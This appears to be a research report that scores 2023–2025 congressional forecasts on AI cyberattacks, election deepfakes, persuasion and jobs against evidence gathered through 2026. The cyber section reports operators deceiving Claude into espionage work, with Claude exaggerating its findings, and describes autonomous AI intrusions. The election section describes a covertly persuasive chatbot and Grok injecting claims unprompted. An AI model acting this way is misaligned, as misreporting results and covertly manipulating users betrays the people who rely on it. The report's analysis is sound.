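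Epoch AI also found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January 2026. The average difference in score was 8 points, roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The four-month lag is shorter than the seven-month average for Chinese models, but 8 points is about seven months of progress at 14 points a year. The two averages are not strictly comparable, because the four-month figure covers open-weight models from any country.

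The difference in ability is useful to a company choosing between two models. For a legislator worried about a dangerous ability, the gap in months is more useful because it indicates how long it will be before anyone can download a model with that ability and remove its safeguards.

### Copying, chips and adoption

Russell's word "copycat" is now disputed. *Faced with less compute and fewer tokens* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies have accused six Chinese companies of training on American models, though analysts told Fortune that this was not the only explanation for China's progress. In this technique, called distillation, a developer trains its own model to imitate a stronger model's answers. If Chinese companies rely heavily on it, they could stay close behind the leaders but find it hard to overtake them, because they would no longer have a stronger model to imitate.

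Efficiency is another explanation. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports Moonshot's claim that it raised computing efficiency by 250 per cent while short of hardware. This is a company's claim relayed by Chinese state media, so it deserves some caution, but K3's independent test results show that Moonshot built a strong model with whatever chips it had, which is why a gap in chips is a poor guide to the gap in models.

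The comparison also looks different when measured by adoption. Chinese models made up 41 per cent of Hugging Face downloads over the previous year, the largest share of any country, according to Xinhua. This doesn't refute Ding, who was talking about how widely Chinese firms and workers use new technology. When a developer in Jakarta or Texas downloads Qwen, it counts toward the 41 per cent but doesn't raise productivity in China.

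### Amodei's forecast about chip plants

The 2023 hearing also included a forecast about chips with a rough deadline. Senator Hawley asked how a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would affect AI production, since a very large share of the chips passes through the island. Russell answered that if it happened tomorrow, "we would be in a huge amount of trouble". Amodei added that moving production to the United States needed to go faster. He thought the timelines looked like "5 years, 7 years", and invited the others to correct him.

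Amodei did not say how much production had to move. If he meant the time needed to get one plant working, the best test is the Arizona plant built by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips. TSMC announced the plant in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024, about four and a half years later. On that reading, he was slightly too pessimistic.

He probably meant more than one plant, though. He knew TSMC was already building in the United States, and said the country had "only started on a small component" of the move. A better criterion is whether American plants could supply most of the advanced chips that US AI companies need if Taiwan's output stopped. One factory running its first production lines does not meet that criterion. A chip also needs packaging, which joins it to its memory, before anyone can use it.

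Amodei's forecast is still unresolved. Its window ends in July 2030, seven years after the hearing. It could fail earlier if the United States became largely self-sufficient well before July 2028, the start of his range.

Amodei compared the figure with his forecast that some "very scary applications" of AI would arrive within two to three years, long before the chip supply would be secure. The first Arizona plant was producing chips within 18 months of his testimony, but its construction had started before he spoke, so that timing is weak evidence of how fast the rest can follow.

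## Cyberattacks: incident reports

In July 2023, Amodei warned senators that he was concerned AI "could be misused on a grand scale" in cybersecurity, nuclear technology and chemistry, as well as in biology. He gave the same two to three years for all four fields, so the window for cyberattacks also closed on 25 July 2026. He had much less evidence for the other three fields than for biology, and wrote only that "we suspect that similar misuse may be possible" in them.

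At the same hearing, Bengio warned that AI would put powerful tools in the hands of "a much broader swath of non-experts and malicious actors", including computer viruses that could defeat the defences of the time. He gave no date or probability, but thought some harmful use was already possible. In September 2024 Saunders told senators that AGI could cause catastrophic harm through "systems autonomously conducting cyberattacks", so his forecast depends on AGI arriving.

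Alex Stamos, then chief trust officer of the security company SentinelOne, wrote in a statement to a House Homeland Security subcommittee that AI technologies were "likely to continue to scale at lightning speeds" (*Written Statement of Alex Stamos*, 2023). His sentence includes a probability word but no event that anyone could check, so it can't be scored.

### What an incident report can show

An incident report describes an attack and is written by someone who investigated it, usually the victim, a security company, a government agency or the AI company whose model the attackers misused. Only the AI company can read what the attackers asked for and what the model did, while a victim usually has to infer AI's role from the traces the attack left.

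But an AI company can see only the attacks that use its own model. Attackers can switch to a competitor's model, or run an open-weight model on their own computers, where no company monitors them. The AI company also may not know what happened inside the victim's network, and it chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse, so they can't show how common such attacks are. OpenAI's list of misbehaving agents has the same limitation.

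### From routine help to espionage

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a database of published reports, lists five state-linked groups that used ChatGPT in February 2024, and classes all five cases as AI assisting a human. The groups had links to China, Iran, North Korea and Russia, and used the chatbot for routine work such as research and translation. Microsoft, which investigated with OpenAI, had not identified any significant attack that relied on the chatbot.

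In August 2025 Anthropic reported that a criminal had used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and demand ransoms, though people still directed the break-ins.

In September 2025 Anthropic detected a cyber espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the human operators deceived Claude about what the work was for, and Claude then did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work on its own. The operators chose the targets and approved the most important steps.

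That percentage depends on how one measures work. The report gives timelines for two stages of the campaign. In one, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In the other, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for five to twenty minutes. People did only about 3 to 5 per cent of the work in those stages if it is measured by time, but far more if it is measured by decisions, because the attack could not advance without their approval.

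Claude also exaggerated its findings, reporting passwords that did not work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to check its results. Anthropic called this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Outsiders could verify little of the account, because the report named no victims and listed no technical traces for other security teams to look for.

### The cases of 2026

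Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), published in the same month as Anthropic's espionage report, similarly found that attackers had moved beyond using AI to save time and were deploying malware that used AI during an attack.

In May 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reported a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, that the group believed criminals had found and exploited with AI's help. According to the report, the criminals were planning a mass attack, which Google may have prevented by finding the flaw before the attack began. Google had not seen the criminals' exchanges with a model. It inferred AI's role partly from the style of the code, which had tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score, and partly from the type of flaw. The style is good evidence that a model wrote the code, but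 weaker evidence that a model found the flaw.

By September the damage was easier to document. Anthropic described a Russian espionage group that used Claude at every stage of its operations. It also described several criminals with suspected links to ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and threatening to publish it. Microsoft had described part of the Russian operation in July, so Anthropic is not the only source for that case. Some details of the criminal cases come only from the criminals themselves, such as their claim that they could remotely control car chargers in the homes of an energy company's customers.

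Two months later, Google reported what its analysts believe was the first attack run entirely by AI, according to Otto's *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (2026). Governments then began reporting cases too. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) covers five attacks on Swiss organisations, three of which run critical infrastructure. The Swiss agency first said that every attack it knew of had succeeded. It later said that four of the five had, and did not explain the change.

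| Reported | Attackers and targets | AI's part | Confirmed damage | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | Five state-linked groups | Assisted people | None tied to AI | *AI Hacking Incidents* |
| August 2025 | One criminal; at least 17 organisations | Worked under close human direction | Stolen data | Anthropic |
| November 2025 | Chinese state-sponsored group; about 30 organisations | 80–90% of tactical work | A handful of break-ins | Anthropic |
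| May 2026 | Criminals planning a mass attack | Probably helped find and exploit a flaw | None known | Google Threat Intelligence Group |
| September 2026 | Russian espionage group; more than 20 organisations | Ran most of the workflow | Over 300,000 national identity records; mail from at least eight organisations | Anthropic |
| September 2026 | Suspected ShinyHunters affiliates; many companies | Nearly all the work in one theft | Over a terabyte from one company; data on about 200 customers of another | Anthropic |
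| November 2026 | Russian speakers; French websites | Every step of the break-in | Not published | Otto |
| November 2026 | Unknown; five Swiss organisations | AI agents carried out the attacks | Four break-ins, no major disruption | The Hacker News |

### The UK agency's forecasts

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre published two forecasts that are much easier to score than the testimony, because both have a time limit and use the British government's Probability Yardstick. The first, *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, was published on 24 January 2024 and covers the following two years. It rates how much AI would help three types of attacker, from novices to the most capable states, with each stage of an attack. It explicitly assumes no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", such as AGI. The second, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, followed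 on 7 May 2025.

| Published | Forecast | NCSC's wording | Outcome by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | AI increases the volume and impact of attacks within two years | "almost certainly" | Some attacks relied on AI; no measure of the total effect |
| January 2024 | Attackers use AI in more advanced ways before 2025 | "unlikely" | No such case among the 2024 reports in the database |
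| January 2024 | AI helps the most capable states move through a network after breaking in | "minimal uplift" | Contradicted by the campaign of September 2025 |
| May 2025 | AI tools give more kinds of attacker the ability to break in | "highly likely" | Happened |
| May 2025 | Fully automated, advanced attacks appear by 2027 | "unlikely" | Depends on the meaning of "advanced" |

The 2024 forecast was right about the near future and too cautious about the second year. It is also inconsistent about novices. In the text, any help with writing malware would "highly likely" go only to attackers who were already capable, but the table lists "moderate uplift" for novices doing the same work. A scorer could mark the agency right or wrong depending on which part they read.

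Even so, a witness could copy most of this format in a page. It covers who would benefit, at which tasks, by when and with what probability, but it doesn't include a quantity. The agency's most confident forecast, that AI would "increase the volume" of attacks, was therefore also the easiest to fulfil, since one extra attack caused by AI would make it true.

### More attacks, and possibly more losses

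The number of published reports has risen steeply. *AI Hacking Incidents* counts 289 between January 2023 and 17 November 2026.

| Year | Reports | AI did attack work itself |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 0 |
| 2024 | 27 | 0 |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 (16%) |
| 2026, to 17 November | 177 | 79 (45%) |

The database grades 146 of the 289 reports as confirmed, 110 as strong and 33 as suspected. Only 57 of the reports have two or more independent publishers. The database defines cyberattacks broadly, and all five cases from 2023 involved faked voices, faces or images.

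These figures include only attacks that someone noticed and wrote up. If investigators had published twice as large a share of AI-assisted attacks in 2026 as in 2025, the count would have doubled even with no increase in attacks. Attacks that AI carries out itself are also more newsworthy, which could inflate their share of the count. But government agencies with their own sources describe the same trend. The Hacker News quotes the NCSC as having seen "a marked rise in AI-assisted cyber attacks" since September 2026.

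The number of AI-assisted attacks can rise even if the total number of attacks does not. Google's chief analyst, John Hultquist, said in ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* that all attackers now probably use AI in some capacity. If so, "AI-assisted" will soon describe nearly every attack, including those that would have happened without AI.

Google's count of exploited zero-days avoids this problem because it includes attacks with and without AI. According to Otto, the count averaged eight a month in 2025 and 11 a month earlier in 2026, then reached 22 in August. If the average were still 11 and flaws turned up independently, well under 1 per cent of months would have 22 or more. The jump is therefore probably not due to chance, but better detection would also raise the count, and August fell after the period covered by Amodei's forecast.

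Losses are harder to link to AI. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center recorded $6.9 billion in reported losses for 2021, $10.3 billion for 2022, $12.5 billion for 2023 and $16.6 billion for 2024. Losses grew by 49 per cent in the year before chatbots became popular, and by 21 and 33 per cent in the two years after. These figures show no rise beyond the earlier trend. However, most of the losses came from fraud rather than break-ins, and the figures end before AI was carrying out much of the work in attacks itself.

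Some more recent cases include direct losses. India's cybersecurity agency has warned of AI-assisted attacks that triggered unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). Isolated cases like these can't show whether total losses in 2026 were above the earlier growth trend.

AI has helped defenders too. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes one AI tool that finds flaws in software and another that repairs them. If such tools work well, they prevent attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, which incident reports don't record. The gains are uneven because a repair protects only the organisations that install it, and attackers can now study a published repair faster than many organisations can apply it. In 2025 the NCSC forecast that there would "almost certainly" be a divide between systems that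 kept pace and a large proportion that did not. The break-ins of late 2026 fit that forecast because, according to the agency, they mostly exploited old weaknesses such as missing or default passwords.

Amodei's forecast was partly right. If "grand scale" means many victims, attackers had reached it by July 2026, since the espionage campaign of 2025 alone had about 30 targets in several countries. But Amodei also wrote about "large-scale destruction", particularly through biology, and about people who could "wreak havoc". In the known cyberattacks, attackers stole a lot of data but destroyed very little.

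### How much skill attackers still need

Anthropic argues that people without advanced skills can now carry out sophisticated attacks. It cites lone criminals and a political activist who ran multi-victim campaigns that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier. According to CyberScoop, the September report also describes Chinese undergraduates running an operation that produced attack code.

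Unlike the biology trials, this evidence has no control group. Anthropic compares what attackers did with its own judgement of what they could have done without AI. The undergraduates may already have been very skilled.

A larger dataset gives a more moderate picture. Anthropic examined 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that the most dangerous users stood out less for technical skill than for orchestration, meaning how well they organised AI to carry out a whole operation. About 560 of the accounts (67.3 per cent) used AI to write malware or other attack tools, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026). Orchestration is also a skill, but it is probably easier to learn, and downloadable software can now do much of it.

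Craig Costello, a computer scientist at Queensland University of Technology, said in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input* (2026) that government-backed groups still had an "edge" in long, targeted operations. He also thought AI let smaller criminal groups do work that used to require a specialist. Both can be true, because novices can improve a great deal and still be less capable than a national intelligence service.

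Bengio's forecast about non-experts held, because it required only that many more people would get such tools, not that they would match experts. His forecast about viruses is closer to a partial success. The Russian group used AI agents to keep its malware hidden from security products, roughly as he described, but the group was already highly skilled, and defenders eventually found it.

### Attacks without a person in control

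In the attack that Google reported in November 2026, an AI system found weaknesses in popular web software, wrote code to exploit them and broke in without asking anyone for approval, but people had built the system, connected it to the models and decided what it was for. Google's analysts said the attack was the first of its kind, but the day after Google published its report, *AI Hacking Incidents* already listed 25 attacks that AI "ran on its own". The two probably define such attacks differently.

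The main change for victims is that attacks are faster. In December 2026, Microsoft described an AI-assisted attack on an internet provider in which the attackers reached subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026). A security team that needs half an hour to respond to an alarm would have been too late to stop it.

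Google's case also bears on the NCSC forecast that "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber attacks" were unlikely to appear by 2027. "Unlikely" means 25 to 35 per cent on the British scale. At the midpoint of 30 per cent, the agency's Brier score is 0.49 if Google's case counts and 0.09 if the period ends without such an attack. The attack was fully automated but probably not advanced, because the tools left conspicuous traces and the known targets were ordinary media, entertainment and education websites. If it doesn't count as advanced, the forecast is still open.

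Taken on its own, the claim that AI systems would carry out cyberattacks autonomously has come true, without AGI. OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems with no human attacker behind them, which matches Saunders's wording more closely than Google's case does. But Saunders was warning about catastrophic harm from AGI. Neither AGI nor the catastrophic harm has occurred, so that forecast remains open on the same terms as his AGI timeline.

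## Election deepfakes: counts and persuasion experiments

Most forecasts in the testimony have no deadline, but warnings about an election can be checked once it is over. In July 2023 Senator Blumenthal asked Amodei, Bengio and Russell what immediate threats they saw to the election of November 2024. That election is now over, as are the midterms of November 2026, in which campaigns used AI far more heavily. Much of the worry was about deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made recordings or images of people saying or doing things they never said or did.

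### The warnings of 2023

Marcus made the most definite forecasts. According to Hendrix, he told senators in May 2023 that AI would create "persuasive lies at a scale humanity has never seen before", that outsiders would use it to affect American elections, and that "democracy itself is threatened". He added that chatbots would "clandestinely shape our opinions", potentially more than social media can.

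At the same hearing, Senator Hawley asked about campaigns and foreign governments that might use AI to predict what voters think and fine-tune their messages. Altman called this one of his areas of greatest concern, which he described more broadly as the models' general ability to manipulate and persuade people, including through one-to-one "interactive disinformation". He then made a more reassuring forecast. People had quickly learned that an image might be photoshopped, he said, and this would be "like that, but on steroids". Hawley's office quoted the concern but omitted the Photoshop comparison in *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023).

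Campaigns now routinely do what Hawley described. Axios' *GOP campaigns go all-in on AI* (2026) reports that Republicans poll simulated voters using software that can also predict how people will respond to an ad.

Russell answered in July that someone could give a system everything a person had published, ask for a disinformation campaign aimed at that person, and then "do that for a million people before lunch", as Hendrix records. He thought this would have a far greater effect than broadcasting the same falsehood to everyone. Bengio worried that people could cheaply retrain a published model to act as a troll. Amodei listed deepfakes, propaganda and manipulation, but didn't say how likely any of them was.

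These warnings conflate three claims: that fakes will circulate, that they will deceive many people, and that they will change who wins. A few examples can prove that fakes circulated. Proving deception requires evidence of what viewers believed, and proving a changed result requires comparing an estimate of the votes moved with the winning margin. None of these witnesses said outright that AI would change a result, though "affect our elections" can easily be read that way.

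### What researchers counted in 2024

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes* covers every case that WIRED magazine had collected from elections around the world in 2024. The researchers, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, judged that the people behind 39 of the deepfakes did not mean to deceive. A Californian candidate with laryngitis, for example, openly used a clone of his own voice to talk to voters. Four of the other 39 cases were financial scams that used politicians' faces, which leaves 35 deceptive political fakes.

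Kapoor and Narayanan also estimated that each deceptive item would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars to make without AI, for example by hiring a video editor or a voice actor. They were checking their own prediction, since they had argued before the elections that AI would not bring a flood of misinformation, and classifying items by intent takes judgement. But other counts are similarly low. A German Marshall Fund list that began in September 2023 has 133 entries. VICE reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre, found 27 AI-generated items that went viral during the European elections, seen mostly by people who already agreed with them.

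Cheap fakes, made by staging a scene or editing real footage with ordinary tools, were much more common. In one, somebody cut the word "not" from a speech by the Indian opposition leader Rahul Gandhi, so that he seemed to predict his opponent's victory. The News Literacy Project, a nonprofit that catalogued false claims about the US election, found cheap fakes seven times as often as AI-generated content.

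Like the counts of cyberattacks, these lists include only what somebody noticed and reported. They would probably miss a recording shared in a family group chat, or a fake good enough to fool everyone. The true number is therefore higher than 78, perhaps much higher. The seven-to-one ratio is a bit more reliable, since cheap fakes sent in private messages go uncounted too.

AI-generated text is the hardest to count. Russell told the senators that nobody would easily be able to tell whether a machine had written a short passage. Ahmed (2026), in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms*, writes that OpenAI reported in October 2026 that Iranian operatives had used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and place almost 100 fabricated stories in small and medium-sized outlets. OpenAI could see the operatives' use of ChatGPT, which was not visible to the editors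 who published the stories.

Counts of fakes also leave out genuine recordings that politicians dismiss as AI-generated. Marcus had warned about this too, saying that when there are enough fabrications, "anybody can deny anything". Kapoor and Narayanan consider it a real danger but excluded it from their study.

### The fake Biden call

In January 2024, people in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated President Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. A political consultant had hired a New Orleans street magician to make the recording, which took 20 minutes and cost $1, according to PolitiFact. The Federal Communications Commission fined the consultant $6 million, and by December 2024 he also faced 13 felony charges. A New Hampshire jury acquitted him in June 2025.

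The call shows how cheap fakes had become to make, but nobody has established how many people, if any, stayed home because of it. The call was a fixed recording, so a human impressionist could also have made it.

Marcus had warned about outsiders, but the consultant was an American professional. Foreign influence operations were also already experimenting with AI, according to The Fulcrum's *AI Disinformation Could Be One of the Biggest Threats* (2026), which cites reports that US intelligence officials declassified in 2024.

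Two of the biggest falsehoods of the campaign's last weeks were the stories about federal hurricane relief and about immigrants eating pets. The security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the spread of either.

### AI against champion debaters

These counts don't measure one-to-one persuasion, which Altman feared. To measure that, researchers have to let AI argue with people and check whether those people change their minds.

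*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled humans, reporting four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the three experiments on political attitudes, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI model that argued for it, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with AI about a neutral topic. Conversations lasted about 14 minutes in the first experiment. The table shows how many points further participants' ratings moved than the control group's.

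| Who did the persuading | Effect |
|---|---|
| Randomly recruited members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI (average of two experiments) | 13.9 |

The debaters, who included four world champions, lost clearly even though they had helped choose the topics, had researched them in advance and could win cash prizes. In the fourth experiment, AI raised about three times as much real money for charity as professional fundraisers did.

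AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the coached debaters took a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37 and did no better than the debaters.

The findings on accuracy are more worrying for elections. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did, and participants who heard more falsehoods were barely more likely to feel that their partner had lied. Altman's comparison with Photoshop depends on people learning to spot deception, but these participants mostly didn't notice the falsehoods.

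Russell's point about tailoring has weaker support. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) summarises two conflicting studies. One found that messages fitted to a reader's psychological profile were significantly more persuasive, and the other found that personalisation made only a small difference. If the second is right, sending a million people individually tailored messages would be only slightly more persuasive than sending them all the same good argument.

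The effects also fade. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. The effect of one short chat with an AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, which was still detectable, while the human persuaders' effect had vanished.

### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

Participants in these persuasion experiments are paid to engage with a political argument. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, instead studied what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes, which is close to the clandestine influence Marcus warned about.

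Researchers built a general-purpose assistant and recruited registered voters from three states to use it. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group used an assistant secretly instructed to argue against the user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified assistant, and one of them also had a single, openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

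| Treatment | Shift in attitude (standard deviations) | Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly income |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point (−1.6 to 3.7) |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points (16.9 to 24.9) |

Participants were rarely exposed to the hidden persuasion. They were supposed to have at least ten conversations a week, but basic income came up in only two or three conversations per person over the whole period, and it never came up for 40 per cent of them. Exposure was this low even with a change partway through the study. After five weeks only a third of the group had seen any mention, so Velez and colleagues added an economics story to everyone's news digest and suggested money-related topics on the home page.

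Missed exposure explains only part of the gap, because a passing remark is also much less persuasive than an argument. If the instructions had no effect on people who never saw a mention, the average effect on the other 60 per cent was about 0.057 standard deviations (0.034 / 0.60), still less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation.

People notice more easily when a chatbot pushes a view harder. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about "white genocide" in South Africa into chats about baseball and sinus treatment, and people soon noticed.

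### From one conversation to an election

Strong persuasion in an experiment is compatible with almost no visible effect on a vote. A rough formula for the change in a candidate's or proposal's support is

$$\Delta = r \times e \times k$$

where $r$ is the share of voters who have the conversation, $e$ is its average effect and $k$ is the share of the effect that survives until they vote. Suppose a campaign gets 2 per cent of voters to argue with its chatbot, which would be quite an achievement. With the 21-point effect from the basic income study, support rises by 0.42 points if everyone votes the same day. If they vote ten months later and keep about 14 per cent of the effect, as in the British experiments, it rises by 0.06 points. Either figure could easily be too high for a presidential race, because voters hold firmer views on candidates than on basic income, and the other side can run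 a chatbot too.

The reach $r$ is much larger for a company that runs a popular chatbot. Xinhua's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections?* (2026) cites a survey in which one in five voters planned to use AI to look into a race on their ballot. The estimated effect of one point is too uncertain to rule out zero, but a hidden push of that size across millions of users could decide a very close contest.

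### The 2026 midterms as a second trial

Some people credit the warnings themselves for how few election deepfakes appeared in 2024. Platforms had made election-safety commitments, and Google and OpenAI stopped their chatbots from answering many election questions. An Indian deepfake maker told Michigan Public (2024) that his country saw few deepfakes because "everybody's afraid of legal notices".

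The midterms are a useful check because several of those restraints had weakened. Reuters' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) noted that Meta and X had dropped professional fact-checking and that no federal rule covered such ads. Most state laws only require disclosure, according to The American Prospect (2026). The Texas law is tougher, but the television station KEYT reports it applies only in the 30 days before an election. AI companies did set up election "war rooms", Newton reported on the day of the vote in *The frontier labs launch election war rooms* (2026). But tests by the Brennan Center, a policy institute, found that most chatbots could not recognise AI-made images, even their own.

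Campaigns used AI-generated ads heavily in the 2026 midterms. The first two rows below come from the Wesleyan Media Project's *Cycle-to-date Total Approaches $2 Billion* and *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). Xinhua's report gives the project's October count, and *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms* (Deck, 2026) gives the final total.

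| Date of count | AI ads identified | Spending on them |
|---|---|---|
| May 2026 | 33 | About $20 million |
| September 2026 | 164 | Just under $80 million |
| October 2026 | 220 | Over $137 million |
| November 2026, after the vote | Not given | $187 million |

Spending on AI-made ads in the entire 2024 cycle was about $50,000. Wesleyan's staff find the ads through news reports, on-screen disclaimers and their own viewing, so they miss any that look real and carry no label. Labels became rarer as the campaign went on. According to Rogelberg (2026), in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*, 48 per cent of the ads had a label in May, but by October more than 70 per cent of AI campaign videos had none.

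These totals include ads that only used AI to improve a picture, so they don't measure deception. But some of the ads were what witnesses had feared. The Republican Party's Senate campaign arm showed a lifelike AI-generated version of James Talarico, a Democratic candidate in Texas, speaking to a camera. An outside group followed with six more AI ads mocking him, some set at events that PolitiFact confirmed were not real. Republican-affiliated groups were behind 90 per cent of the midterm ads. The witnesses had talked mostly about outsiders and trolls, but the heaviest known users were American campaigns buying airtime.

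The jump from $50,000 to $187 million somewhat supports the idea that caution held fakes back in 2024, but it doesn't prove it, because video tools also became much better and cheaper in those two years. The prevented-harm argument is weaker for election results. Rules about AI did nothing to stop cheap fakes made without AI, which were more common and could spread the same lies for a few hundred dollars. If convincing fakes were enough to swing a national election, somebody could have done it with those.

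No one is publicly known to have shown that AI ads decided a race in 2026, though researchers have had only a month to study the question. Route Fifty's *AI’s elections impact likely to grow next year, report warns* (2025) describes how John Reid in Virginia debated an AI version of his opponent, and how Andrew Cuomo briefly posted a deepfake ad attacking Zohran Mamdani in New York. Reid and Cuomo both lost, so a fake doesn't guarantee a win, but they might have lost by more without AI.

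### Verdicts for two elections

| Claim | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI fakes circulate | Held | Held |
| AI fakes deceive many people | Not scoreable | Not scoreable |
| AI fakes change who wins | Failed | Failed, on early evidence |

Marcus was right that outsiders would use AI to try to influence elections. If "affect" means changing a result, he was wrong about 2024, as far as public evidence shows. An undetected effect in a close state is possible, but a scorer can't mark a forecast as "held" based on an effect nobody has found. The claim that "democracy itself is threatened" has no threshold or date, so it gets no verdict.

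The claim that deepfakes would deceive many people cannot be scored, because no witness said how many "many" meant and hardly anyone measured what viewers of particular fakes believed. The limited evidence from 2024 leans against the claim, since the viral fakes in Europe mostly reached people who already agreed with their message. The ads of 2026 had far more money behind them. A cheap way to start testing whether they deceived voters would be a survey that showed voters the Talarico video and asked whether he had said those words.

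Altman expressed concern about interactive disinformation but did not forecast it, so his statement cannot be scored as right or wrong. The experiments show that his concern about what AI systems can do was well founded. Russell's remark about a million people before lunch also described what systems could already do. Generating that many messages in a four-hour morning means writing about 70 a second, which is possible with enough rented computers. Getting a million people to read them and then reply for 14 minutes is much harder.

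## Job losses: labour statistics

At the hearing of 16 May 2023, Senator Blumenthal said his "biggest nightmare" was a new industrial revolution that would displace millions of workers. The witnesses Altman, Christina Montgomery of IBM and Marcus all expected AI to change work a great deal, but none of them forecast mass unemployment or predicted how many jobs would be lost or how high unemployment would rise.

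### What witnesses forecast about work

Blumenthal quoted Altman's earlier remark that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence, and suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. According to Hendrix's transcript, Altman expected a significant effect on jobs but thought it very difficult to say what it would look like. He said GPT-4 was good at "doing tasks, not jobs", but would "entirely automate away some jobs" and create new ones "that we believe will be much better".

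His written statement, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), was vaguer. He expected a near-term mix of higher productivity and job creation, transformation and displacement, and said OpenAI was still trying to work out the proportions. This forecast is very hard to get wrong because it includes both gains and losses without giving their proportions.

Montgomery said AI would change every job. She expected it to create some jobs and transform many more, while others would "transition away". The firmest number in her answer was IBM's pledge to train 30 million people by 2030, which is not a forecast.

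Marcus disagreed with the other two about history. He said new technologies had always brought new professions, but "I think this one's gonna be different". He asked whether it would take ten years or a hundred, and said he didn't think anybody knew.

The clearest dated claim came from Roman Yampolskiy, who told a UK parliamentary committee in December 2025 to expect unprecedented unemployment along with human-level AI, which he predicted would arrive between 2027 and 2030. Amodei's widely quoted warning was more detailed, but he gave it in an Axios interview in May 2025, not in testimony. He said AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent within one to five years.

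### Three kinds of data

**National totals** come from government surveys of households and employers. They would reveal mass unemployment quickly, but they can hide large losses in a small group. If an occupation employs 1 per cent of all workers and loses a fifth of its jobs, total employment falls by only 0.2 per cent, even if none of those who lost their jobs find other work.

Payroll records show how many people of each age work in each occupation, so researchers can compare occupations whose tasks AI can do with those it barely affects. This comparison can reveal losses that don't show up in national totals. But the records don't include employers' reasons for hiring fewer people, so researchers have to rule out other causes.

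**Attributed layoffs** are job cuts for which an employer publicly named AI as the reason. This is the only one of the three measures that includes a cause, but the employer supplies that cause, and the count leaves out people who were never hired.

### Young workers and national totals, 2023 to 2025

The national totals for these years show a slowing job market, but not a wave of AI layoffs. US employers made 21.2 million layoffs and discharges in 2025, up 1.2 million from 2024, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey News Release* (2026). They also made 1.5 million fewer hires, and 1.3 million fewer workers quit.

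In October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, measured how fast the mix of occupations was changing and compared this with the years when computers and the internet spread. It found no discernible disruption in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the internet's early years, but the faster change had begun before ChatGPT came out.

However, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford, found a 13 per cent relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI. Employment among older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The paper used payroll records from ADP, the largest US payroll company.

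A relative decline can be large even when few people have lost a job. If young people's employment fell by 4 per cent in exposed occupations and rose by 10 per cent in the others, the relative decline would be about 13 per cent (0.96 / 1.10 ≈ 0.87).

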